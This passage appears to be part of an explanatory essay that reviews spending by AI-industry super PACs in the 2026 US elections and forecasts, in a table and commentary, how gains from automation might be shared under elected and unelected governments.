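AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races this election cycle, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has received much of its money from Anthropic.

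*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives another total, $72.3 million. Groups favouring light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stricter rules or opposed the industry's power spent $44.4 million. Both totals cover spending on AI policy in general, and none of the main groups campaigned primarily over how to divide AI profits.

The two large networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, in a primary in the state (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Spending on candidates who are certain to win doesn't change the result, but it may buy their goodwill.

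Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. In South Carolina, it spent $4.8 million backing a Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

These defeats are weak evidence that AI money cannot win elections, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in a wave that had many causes. Public First's Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost, so party explains the results better than AI policy does. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI did not decide most people's votes outside some local contests, but that the result makes strong AI legislation much more likely.

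*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares fell sharply after the result because investors feared Democrats would slow the building of data centres. Votes can therefore still cost AI owners a great deal of money.

But the owners have spent only a small part of what they could. The $79 million is less than half a per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter. AI money also paid for much of the campaign on both sides, with the owners divided over regulation. They might be more united against a law that took half their shares.

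### What to expect if labour stays necessary, and if it doesn't

These forecasts combine the historical cases with the arguments about automation. The top row rests on much more evidence than the bottom one, because no society has yet done without most human work.

| | Elected government | Unelected government |
|---|---|---|
| Labour stays necessary | Most people become better off, mainly through wages, though possibly after a long delay | Wages rise where workers can change employers, with few new political rights |
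| Labour is no longer necessary | Most people become better off through taxes or public ownership, if elections still work | Sharing depends on the ruler, who can take it back |

If labour stays necessary under elected governments, most people should be able to gain without violence. The delay before they gain should be shorter than Britain's sixty years, because most adults can already vote. Some occupations could still collapse as handloom weaving did, and owners could take a growing share of income while wages rise, as they have in the United States.

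Under an unelected government that still needs workers, their share of the gain depends largely on whether they can leave their employers. Rulers may keep most of the gain if they can tie workers to a job, as eastern European lords did after the Black Death. Rulers who must compete for skilled people will have to pay them well, but can do so without holding elections.

If labour is no longer necessary, elected governments will probably still give people enough to live on, because voters will demand it and a much larger economy could easily afford it. The public is less likely to keep its present share of income, because owners would have more money to spend on politics, and Alaska's politicians have already let a popular dividend shrink. The most dangerous period may come before labour becomes unnecessary, when many people have lost their jobs but output has not grown enough to make compensation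 cheap. Countries that pass taxes or acquire public stakes while workers can still strike should do better than countries that wait.

Unelected governments that no longer need workers could differ as much as Qatar and Equatorial Guinea do in how much they share. A rich ruler might pay generously out of kindness, pride or rivalry with neighbours. Fear of revolt helped bring schools to Oman, but it would matter much less to a ruler protected by machines, who could still save money by recognising fewer people as citizens. A democracy could also become an autocracy after it automates, and its people would then be unable to reverse the change by striking or by counting on soldiers to refuse orders.
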